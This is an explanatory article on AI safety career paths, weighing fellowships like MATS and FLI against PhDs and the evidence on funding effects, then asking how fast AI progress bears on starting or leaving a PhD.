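Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the programme, but that figure doesn't show how many were first authors or had papers at top ML conferences. Projects with several fellows and mentors may leave some students as middle authors. A student who needs a first-author paper should discuss authorship with the mentor before choosing a project.

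Applying takes time too. The first stage of the MATS application takes a few hours and includes two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental research who get further may take a coding test of three to five hours, then answer questions from individual mentors and sometimes do interviews or another test. Most applicants are rejected after spending perhaps a day, but someone who gets close to an offer could easily spend a week.

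Fellowship application schedules can be awkward for students. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 programme closed on 6 September 2026, and the central tests took place later that month. ICLR papers were due on 25 September, so a student could have been taking a coding test while trying to finish a paper. OpenAI's applications closed on 3 May, but applicants might not have heard until 25 July, which left successful ones about seven weeks to arrange leave from their university.

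Programmes also select partly on the experience and references that students hope to get from them. MATS favours applicants with relevant research experience, and Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for references. These criteria may be hardest to meet for the students who most need a mentor in the field, such as those whose advisors have no links to safety. However, Anthropic and OpenAI say they care more about research ability than credentials, which should help good engineers with few papers.

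A student with a supportive advisor and a free summer gives up little by joining a programme and could gain both a paper and a reference that safety teams trust. A programme is a gamble for a student who is already behind on papers, because few applicants get in and those who do may not finish with a first-author paper. That student may be better off asking a safety researcher to help supervise a project they have already started.

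## Whether the funding changed what students worked on

A student who wins a safety fellowship and then writes safety papers might have written the same papers without the fellowship. Measuring its effect means comparing the student's research with what the same student would have done if rejected. Nobody can observe what would have happened after a rejection, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from similar people who didn't get the money.

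An award can draw someone into safety who would otherwise have spent the PhD on another subject. It can let a committed student stay when an advisor's grant would have pulled them away. Or it can pay for work that would have happened anyway. The three students may end up with identical CVs, and only a subtraction separates them:

effect of the award = (years on safety with it) − (years on safety without it)

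| What the award does | Years with it | Years without it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draws the student into safety | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lets a committed student stay | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Pays for work that would have happened anyway | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose a funder supports one student of the first kind, three of the second and six of the third. Together the ten students do 50 years of safety research, but only 14 of those years are due to the funding. Open Philanthropy's 2021 fellows cost about $250,000 each. At that price, the funder pays $50,000 per year of safety research if it counts all 50 years, and about $179,000 if it counts only the 14 it added.

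### The Buterin fellows

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its fellows have had "a deep and lasting impact", and as evidence it names the fellows and lists 15 papers. For the eight PhD fellows from 2022, the table shows their research at the time of the award, as Jones described it, alongside the later papers on FLI's list. The sorting into safety problems and safety-adjacent topics is rough.

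| Fellow | Research at the time of the award | Type | Papers on FLI's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usman Anwar | Inferring constraints from behaviour, limiting side effects | Safety | Joint paper on the limits of training models with human feedback |
| Stephen Casper | Interpretability and robustness | Adjacent | The same joint paper, and two on getting language models to misbehave |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | Safe reinforcement learning | Safety | The same joint paper |
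| Erik Jenner | Aligning very powerful AI | Safety | None |
| Zhijing Jin | Language processing for social good, causality | Adjacent | 11 from her lab |
| Erik Jones | Robustness | Adjacent | None |
| Alexander Pan | Alignment, robustness, anomaly detection | Safety | None |
| Johannes Treutlein | Whether a model's goals hold up in new situations | Safety | None |

All eight came from safety or neighbouring topics. These descriptions may include plans as well as past work, but Open Philanthropy's profiles of some of the same students also suggest earlier involvement in safety. Jenner had already worked on how AI systems can learn goals from people with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research group at Berkeley, and Chen had been an intern there. So the fellowship probably drew few of these students into safety, unless some had moved towards it in order to apply. Swedish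 researchers who applied for targeted grants, for example, moved towards the grants' subject whether or not they won.

The fellowship could still have helped them stay. However, FLI split the cost of five fellowships (Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein) with Open Philanthropy, which might have paid the whole amount if FLI had not existed. In those five cases, FLI's half may mainly have freed Open Philanthropy's money for other uses.

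Jin's record shows how hard it is to tell from a list of papers whether funding changed someone's research. Before the award, she was using causal methods to make language models more robust and easier to explain. Of the 11 later papers, three are about harmful requests and safeguards, including one on fine-tuning. Two are on interpretability, two on cooperation between AI agents, two on moral judgement and human rights, and two on politics and content moderation. That looks like a partial move towards safety, but much language research moved the same way after ChatGPT. One of the 11 appeared at NeurIPS 2022, whose deadline was that May, so Jin had probably done most of the work before the fellowship could have paid for it. Others in her lab wrote many of the papers. She is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and if the fellowship helped her get there, its largest effect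 may be on what her students study.

FLI still lists the other seven at the universities where they took up the award. Someone who started a US PhD in 2022 and takes the median time will finish in 2028, so it is early to count next jobs. It is even earlier for the seven later fellows: Yawen Duan, Caspar Oesterheld and Kayo Yin (2023), Luke Bailey and Angira Sharma (2024), and Samyak Jain and Jared Moore (2025). Among these later fellows, FLI lists a paper only for Duan, who contributed to a survey of alignment research.

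A fuller count, using every fellow's publications, could show whether fellows stayed in safety and whether they took on slower problems, but not why. It would also miss projects that never produced a paper, which are the ones a fellowship is supposed to make possible. The funding may be most likely to have made a difference for Nisan Stiennon, FLI's first postdoctoral fellow, who worked on agent foundations, because few other employers pay for that kind of theory.

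### Open Philanthropy's fellows

Eight of the eleven students in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class had already started their PhDs. Adam Gleave was in his fifth year. He had shown that an AI player can beat another by behaving in seemingly random ways, and had developed a way to check the goals a system learns from people. The award could have affected how he finished his PhD and what he did next, but it could hardly have changed the subject of his thesis. Lauro Langosco was already working on alignment with David Krueger at Cambridge and had interned at CHAI. Maksym Andriushchenko had helped build a standard benchmark for robustness.

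Daniel Kunin, the fellow who used physics to study neural networks, is a better test of whether the money drew anyone into safety research, because his subject was the furthest from safety in the class. If his later papers turned towards safety while those of similar students at Stanford didn't, the fellowship would be a plausible reason. But one student isn't enough to show whether the funding changed what students worked on, and Open Philanthropy's announcement covers only what the fellows were doing when they won.

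The timing of funding probably matters a lot. In *How the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship is slowly turning into a dissertation grant*, the anthropologist John Hawks argues that money awarded before the PhD lets students choose a programme independently and can draw them in from other fields. He says students who win in their second year have usually written the proposal with an advisor's help, and the award ties them more closely to that advisor. This is an opinion based partly on his own experience as a fellow, but it fits the way US students find advisors. A safety funder that wants to change what students work on should probably fund people before they apply to PhD programmes.

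### What MATS participants report

MATS has published more about outcomes than the fellowship funders have. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) asked participants in that summer's programme, which had 60 people, what they would have done otherwise. Half might have done research on their own, 46% might have studied on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. (They could choose more than one answer.)

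MATS participants described different effects in their comments. One said that without the programme they would have been writing a pure mathematics thesis, "probably unrelated to alignment". Another would have worked with the same mentor, but remotely, and a third would have been helping with research to make AI more capable. All 17 people who answered an optional question thought they would have spent the summer less usefully without MATS, and eight of them said much less usefully. However, people who have just finished a programme they enjoyed are likely to say this, and only about 10% of the participants were PhD students.

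MATS can change someone's topic directly, since about a quarter of participants had a project assigned to them or picked one from a list. Another quarter had complete control over their project. It is less clear whether the change lasts once a student goes back to an advisor. At the end of the summer, 75% still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

A year later, a follow-up, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), got replies from 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Several had started research organisations, which may have drawn other people into safety. Three said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general ability. So a programme can also help people into work that safety funders didn't mean to support.

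The most recent survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS breaks down the results for 106 of them by the last programme they attended. Adding up those groups gives:

| Since MATS | Respondents, out of 106 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published anything | 68 | 64% |
| Published at a leading conference | 35 | 33% |
| Received funding | 49 | 46% |

People from the newest programmes had had little time to publish, which lowers the publication figures. Among the 73 people from earlier programmes, 77% had published something.

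The employment figures are harder to use because the analysis probably made a mistake in sorting employers. The table implies that 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, so at least three-quarters would have to be counted in both groups. The written summary gives a share of 50–80% or more for safety organisations, depending on the programme.

Alumni also said how MATS had helped them:

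| What helped | Times mentioned |
| --- | --- |
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills come first in the table, but according to the summary, connections and résumés "dominate" and alumni named skills less often. The summary is right only if one combines résumés, connections and references, which together got 75 mentions. Either way, these answers are about careers and don't show whether MATS changed which problems people worked on.

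MATS warns that the survey attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. This bias could be large. If the response rate was 46%, as in the earlier survey, and 64% of those who replied had published, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 29% (if none of the others had published) to 83% (if all of them had). Even if everyone had replied, the survey couldn't show whether the programme changed what they worked on, because people who apply to a safety programme already want to work on safety.

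### Long, flexible funding in biology

The closest good evidence on whether more flexible funding changes research topics comes from established biologists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US non-profit that funds people instead of projects. HHMI appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change direction. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it funds the scientist for two more years. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project the scientist has described in detail.

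The study compared scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH money. Dropping people with no good match left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 in the comparison group. The study weighted and compared the two groups much as the ICLR study did with accepted and rejected authors.

| Papers per scientist | Estimated effect of HHMI funding |
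| --- | --- |
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the most-cited 5% | +55% |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | +97% |

HHMI scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of greater risk-taking. But the scientists published more papers overall, so the share that flopped may not have risen much.

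HHMI scientists also changed topics somewhat more than the comparison group. Keywords from before the appointment reappeared about 10% less often in their later papers, and their new keywords were more recent. This is a modest change for some of the most generous funding in science. The difference may also overstate the funding's effect, because HHMI's judges could have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI scientists had large research budgets as well, so the study can't fully separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money.

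PhD students are in a very different position from the HHMI scientists, who ran labs of 10 to 25 people and published an average of 29 papers in their first five years. The scientists' output pulled ahead of the comparison group's only after four or five years, about when a student's fellowship would run out. HHMI's first review was also lenient, ending 15.5% of appointments compared with 28.3% at the second. A student's first serious review is the job market, where employers have no reason to be lenient. The study therefore suggests that safety funders would get more adventurous research by supporting the same person through the PhD and the postdoc than by funding the PhD alone.

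Project grants don't always prevent bold work. In 1980, NIH reviewers told the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his application. He put most of his effort into that project anyway, and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. But he had his own lab, and a student who ignored an advisor's grant in the same way would be taking a bigger risk.

### Fellowships for US students

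Studies of the NSF's graduate fellowship cover the right career stage, but mostly in fields other than machine learning. An evaluation by the research organisation NORC used an NSF-funded survey of 7,014 current and former fellows and 3,199 runners-up with honourable mentions (NSF 2014). About 78% of those contacted replied. To estimate the fellowship's effects, NORC used only fellows and runners-up whom reviewers had put in the same quality group, and weighted them to have similar backgrounds.

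It reported differences as effect sizes:

effect size = (fellows' average − runners-up's average) / standard deviation

| What NORC asked about | Effect size | Clear difference? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunities to choose research projects | 0.10 | Yes |
| Ease of changing advisor | 0.02 | No |
| Ease of changing department | −0.05 | No |
| Actually changing field of study | −0.06 | No |

An effect size of 0.10 means that the average fellow felt freer to choose projects than 54% of the runners-up did, compared with 50% if the money had made no difference. This effect is small, but it is the most direct evidence on topic lock-in from any fellowship. Fellows also reported slightly less research training. The effect on project choice may be larger in machine learning, where so many students depend on assistantships. But people strong enough to be runners-up for an NSF fellowship can often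 choose between several advisors, and safety funders pick equally strong students, so the effect may be small for them too.

A fellowship can also affect people who never receive it. University administrators told NORC that when the NSF paid for one student, the department could use the money it saved to support another. So a safety fellowship given to someone who would have done the same work anyway might still fund an extra student, though that student would probably work on the advisor's topic.

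The apparent effect of a fellowship depends heavily on the comparison group. *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows (1994–2011)* (Le and Bartolone, 2015) reports that 81% of fellows with PhDs worked in research and development, compared with 65% of similar US PhDs. When fellows were instead compared with applicants who received an honourable mention, including people without PhDs in both groups, the figures were 69% and 66%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Most of the gap seems to come from who applies and who reaches the final round. A safety funder that compares its fellows with ordinary machine learning students will therefore overestimate the effect of its funding.

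Fellowships may also help the strongest students least. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that winning the NSF award raised publication counts overall, but not among those who ended up in the top 10% of their field for publications. That group had only 184 people. If the pattern holds, a competition that chooses four students from 397 probably picks many who would have succeeded without it.

There is better evidence that money keeps people in a field. According to *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, an NIH postdoctoral fellowship raised the chance of later winning NIH research money by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning a standard NIH project grant, a sign of an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. If safety fellowships had an effect of that size, about one fellow in 15 would stay in the field because of the fellowship. The effect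 could be larger, because safety has fewer other funders, or smaller, because frontier labs now hire many safety researchers.

Higher pay might attract new people. *Supporting the Best and Brightest in Science and Engineering* estimates that a 10% rise in the NSF stipend brings 8–10% more applications, and suggests that some strong students would otherwise choose other careers. But applying takes little effort, and a student who applies for safety money may do the same research under a new description.

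### A test that could settle it

Funders could learn much more by following the applicants they narrowly rejected. Reviewers usually score applications, and applicants just below the cutoff for an award are probably very similar to those just above it. The difference in what the two groups later study is a fair estimate of the award's effect. HHMI's reviewers gave only letter grades, which were too coarse for this comparison, so a funder needs to keep detailed scores from the start.

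A partial lottery would be more reliable. A funder with money for 20 students could choose the ten best applicants as usual, then draw the other ten at random from the next 20. The funder could then follow the ten who miss out to see what happens without the award, including how many find other safety funding.

Small numbers are the main difficulty. Suppose a fraction *a* of the winners and a fraction *b* of the others are working on safety three years later. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

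*n* = 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

people. If the award raises the share from 60% to 80%, that is about 78 in each group. The lottery above would take eight rounds to get there. FLI has chosen 15 PhD fellows in four years, so it would need to work with other funders. MATS could do it alone, since about 600 people reach its final stage for 120 places, although a three-month placement is a much weaker treatment than five years of pay.

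The researchers should ask all applicants, before the decision, what they will do if they are rejected. Comparing those answers with what rejected applicants do would show how far to trust MATS participants' accounts of what they would have done without the program. Applicants' earlier papers would help distinguish people the award drew into safety from people it helped to stay. Two people could sort each student's projects by topic without knowing who won the award. They could include unfinished projects, so that a failed year on the shutdown problem counts as a year on safety.

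A researcher could try a version of this without waiting for a funder, because the NSF publishes the names of its fellowship winners and honourable mentions every year, including those in computing. The researcher could compare both groups' theses with their supervisors' papers, as the French study did. Few of these students will have worked on safety, but the results would show whether a fellowship gives computing students in general more freedom from their advisors in choosing a topic.

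## Starting, finishing or leaving a PhD while AI advances quickly

Someone who starts a US computing PhD in September 2027 and takes the median time will graduate in 2033. Training for that long makes sense only if the field still needs new researchers by then. Safety researchers were already arguing about this in 2024, mostly in essays and comments, and AI has advanced quickly since.

### The case for a PhD

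Gleave and colleagues defend the PhD as training for research leads. They argue that AI safety is short of people who can come up with new ideas and judge which are worth pursuing. Learning this takes about five years, and a PhD offers both a mentor and the freedom to explore. Independent researchers have that freedom but struggle to find a mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of a mentor's time every other week. Engineers at a company have colleagues to learn from, but usually carry out someone else's agenda.

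Gleave doesn't think most people in AI safety should do a PhD. Someone who wants to become very good at running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team. He accepts that the argument depends on AI timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI will at least match human experts at most tasks. A PhD "looks unattractive" to him if transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is likely within five years. If it is ten years away, a new research lead would still have about five years to be useful after the PhD.

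Some commenters doubted that a PhD teaches good research. One wrote that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, make people possessive about ideas, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job was better preparation than a PhD under an advisor with these faults. Gleave agreed that such labs exist and that students should avoid them. But he thought even a mediocre PhD teaches basic habits, such as comparing a method with a simple alternative, repeating an experiment with different random starting points, and reporting uncertainty. He often finds these missing in work by safety researchers with neither a PhD nor a close mentor.

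Both sides rely on what they have seen. Nobody seems to have tested whether a PhD improves research judgement, for instance by choosing at random for people who can't decide whether to accept a place.

### The case against

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes four main claims. Most academic papers never affect what companies or governments do. Academics don't know which problems are urgent, because the labs see them first. Academics also lack computing power and access to the best models. And a PhD takes three to seven years, often with some harm to the student's mental health.

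The claim about papers is the author's impression, and the essay exempts fundamental research, which is supposed to help with later breakthroughs. Work on the shutdown problem fits that description. A lack of inside information hurts students more on the monitoring problem, where they could spend two years on a weakness that a lab has already fixed.

In the comments, the author calls computing power a "medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a larger budget has to like it enough to try it at scale. The author regularly gave up on experiments for lack of computing power. A job at a company doesn't always solve this, since some employees told Transformer that they had little more access to it than academics. Anyone with an offer should ask which models and how much computing power the team can use.

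A PhD locks people in less firmly than a fixed-term contract might, because students can leave. The essay's author planned from the start to reconsider partway through, and left after becoming unhappy and losing faith in the work. The author thinks too few people quit, because quitting can feel like failure. Staying also has a less visible risk. The forum post *How to PhD* warns that students who lose touch with the field can finish the degree less useful than when they started.

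The essay also gives a good argument for doing a PhD. A safety-minded student may take a university place that would otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation that didn't hire the student would hire another safety researcher. One commenter said that a PhD is the easiest source of research funding for someone who doesn't already have one.

### How soon AI might replace researchers

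The latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI is progressing, fall well within Gleave's five years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

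Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress 1.9 times as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That implies AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, the group had estimated less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November, even using its most aggressive model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR's measurement covers clearly defined tasks, so research with vaguer goals may not have sped up as much.

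The group's forecasts have changed several times this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved one forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast was for when AI would be so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier, and the large revision came less than three months later.

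A single forecast that could change again by spring isn't a good enough reason to leave a PhD. But all three of these updates shortened the timelines, so the fact that forecasts keep changing is no reason to expect more time.

### What AI agents do to junior research jobs

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. New PhD students often start with similar work. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when someone who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 will still be in their first year.

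The Rundown AI reports how much more of this work AI agents did at two labs over the year:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

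OpenAI's improvement may come partly from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Success also depends on the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years and research judgement to become more valuable. Senior engineers get more out of coding agents because they can tell when an agent's code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept such code, and someone has to rewrite it later. Agents may therefore make it harder to get a first job, even at an organisation that is short of staff.

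This supports Gleave's view that judgement is the skill to learn, but good judgement may not stay scarce for long. People at OpenAI still choose research priorities, and the researchers it interviewed criticised the agents' judgement. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest models. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better at coming up with ideas. A student who spends five years learning to choose good projects might graduate after AI has learned to do the same.

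PhD students could also use agents to finish projects faster. But the median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, which is more than three weeks' pay for a typical research assistant. Students will benefit, but much less than researchers at the labs.

Students also risk choosing a problem that AI progress makes irrelevant. In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, Bhalgat (2025), then a fourth-year PhD student at Oxford, recommends problems that "age well", such as evaluation, safety and privacy. For example, a good definition of shutdown behaviour wouldn't go out of date with the next model, although an AI system might find it before the student does.

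### What a delay costs

An adviser at 80,000 Hours argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that personal fit matters more than forecasts. The post includes a simple calculation based on forecasts from early 2023. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus then gave a 41% chance that AI with human-level general ability was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it already existed, leaving 91% for the future. If research becomes worthless once such AI arrives, someone who delays their career by six years keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would still be worthwhile if it made their later work a little more than twice as good.

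That calculation is exact only if AI is equally likely to arrive in each remaining year, and if retirement doesn't matter. On the same assumptions, let *h* be the number of years within which someone thinks there is a 50% chance of transformative AI. A delay of *d* years then leaves

share of useful time remaining = 0.5^(*d* / *h*)

For a five-year PhD that produces nothing useful along the way, this gives:

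| 50% chance of transformative AI within | Share of useful time left after the PhD | How much better later work must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3% | 32 times |
| 3 years | 31% | 3.2 times |
| 5 years | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 years | 71% | 1.4 times |

The table also helps with a dispute in the comments on Gleave's essay. One commenter pointed out that AI arriving "within ten years" might arrive next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD could be worth doing if it made someone's work three times as good, even if it left them half as long to do it. In this model, a tripling is enough to justify the PhD if the 50% date is at least a little over three years away.

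Most PhD students do some useful work, though. The 80,000 Hours adviser compares a PhD to an entry-level research job and mentions a notable paper that Collin Burns wrote in his second year. A student with a safety thesis therefore loses less than the table suggests. A commenter objected that a PhD should still have to suit someone better when timelines are shorter. That objection is much stronger now, because personal fit is unlikely to make anyone's work 32 times better.

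### An offer with three years left

Maya, a hypothetical student, has three years left of a US PhD on interpretability when a safety team offers her a job. Suppose a year of work on the team is worth 1 and a year on her thesis is worth 0.4. If she finishes the PhD, each later year of work is worth 1.25, because she will have better judgement and a wider choice of jobs. These values are invented.

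Transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within one year on the short timeline, roughly in line with Lifland and colleagues' forecast, and within ten years on the long timeline. On the long timeline, Maya can expect 14.4 useful years, 2.7 in the next three years and 11.7 afterwards, so finishing is worth 0.4 × 2.7 + 1.25 × 11.7 ≈ 15.7. On the short timeline, she can expect only 1.4 useful years in total.

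| What Maya does | Short timeline | Long timeline | 50% chance of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves for the job | 1.4 | 14.4 | 7.9 |
| Works there for a year, then returns and finishes | 1.1 | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| Finishes first | 0.7 | 15.7 | 8.2 |

Leaving is worth twice as much as finishing on the short timeline, while finishing is slightly better on the long one. To break even with leaving, finishing would have to make each later year of work 5.2 times as valuable on the short timeline, but only 14% more valuable on the long one. If there is a 20% chance that Maya won't get another offer, and she couldn't work on safety without one, the 14% becomes 42%.

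Returning to the PhD does best in the last column because most of the useful years are on the long timeline. But work done shortly before transformative AI may matter more. If each year on the short timeline counts ten times as much, leaving scores 14.4, taking a year away scores 13.3 and finishing the PhD first scores 11.5.

The table also counts everything Maya does on the team as her own contribution. If the team's second choice would do the job 70% as well, she adds only 0.3 a year by taking it, which is less than her thesis is worth. The gap between her and the second choice may be larger in practice, because safety organisations struggle to find people who need little supervision.

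A leave of absence lets Maya try the job without giving up the degree. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of the year, the probability that the short timeline is right falls from 50% to about 35%, and she will have seen how the lab's research is going. But her university has to approve the leave, and her advisor may have given her funding to someone else by the time she returns. She should get the return date and the funding in writing.

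She might also be able to finish sooner, perhaps in six months, if her existing papers are nearly enough for a thesis. To make up for that delay, finishing would only need to make her later work 25% more valuable on the short timeline and 2% on the long one. She could ask the team to hold the job for her until she finishes.

A student visa limits these choices. In the US, the visa generally depends on enrollment, so Maya could lose her right to stay if she withdrew or took leave before the employer had arranged another visa. Graduates can normally work for a limited time after finishing a degree, and a master's awarded during the PhD may qualify her for this. She should talk to her university's international office before accepting the offer, and stay enrolled until she has permission to work.

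### Which course suits whom

Future professors need the degree, and their path is also the longest. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027, does a two-year postdoc and spends six years on the tenure track would get tenure around 2041. A student who already has several good papers and a year left has a much better reason to continue than a prospective student has to start.

Future research leads have good reason to do a PhD if they expect to have ten years or more and have found an advisor who gives them freedom. But *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree, although Gleave's impression is that most research leads at such organisations have PhDs.

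New research leads may also struggle to find a job that lets them lead. In a 2024 comment on Gleave's essay *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Ryan Carey wrote that large funders mostly wanted work on a few set topics, while small ones could take months to decide and then pay for only a year. Gleave agreed that people with unusual ideas got little support, and blamed this largely on grantmakers' lack of time. A student with an unusual agenda should find out who might fund it before spending five years developing it.

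Engineers should usually take a job rather than do a PhD. Bhalgat thinks three or four years as a research engineer can be more relevant experience than a PhD, especially in areas that need a lot of computing. Because AI agents are taking over routine coding, a new engineer should look for a team where senior people will review their work and explain what is wrong with it.

**People without a safety offer** give up the least by starting a PhD, especially if they have a good advisor and funding that leaves them free to work on safety. They can keep applying for jobs and training programmes, and leave if something better comes up. In *You should consider applying to PhDs soon*, bilalchughtai (2024) argues that applying takes fairly little effort and keeps the option open. Many deadlines fall on 15 December, but successful applicants usually have until spring to decide, and by then they may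 know whether they have an offer from a safety team.
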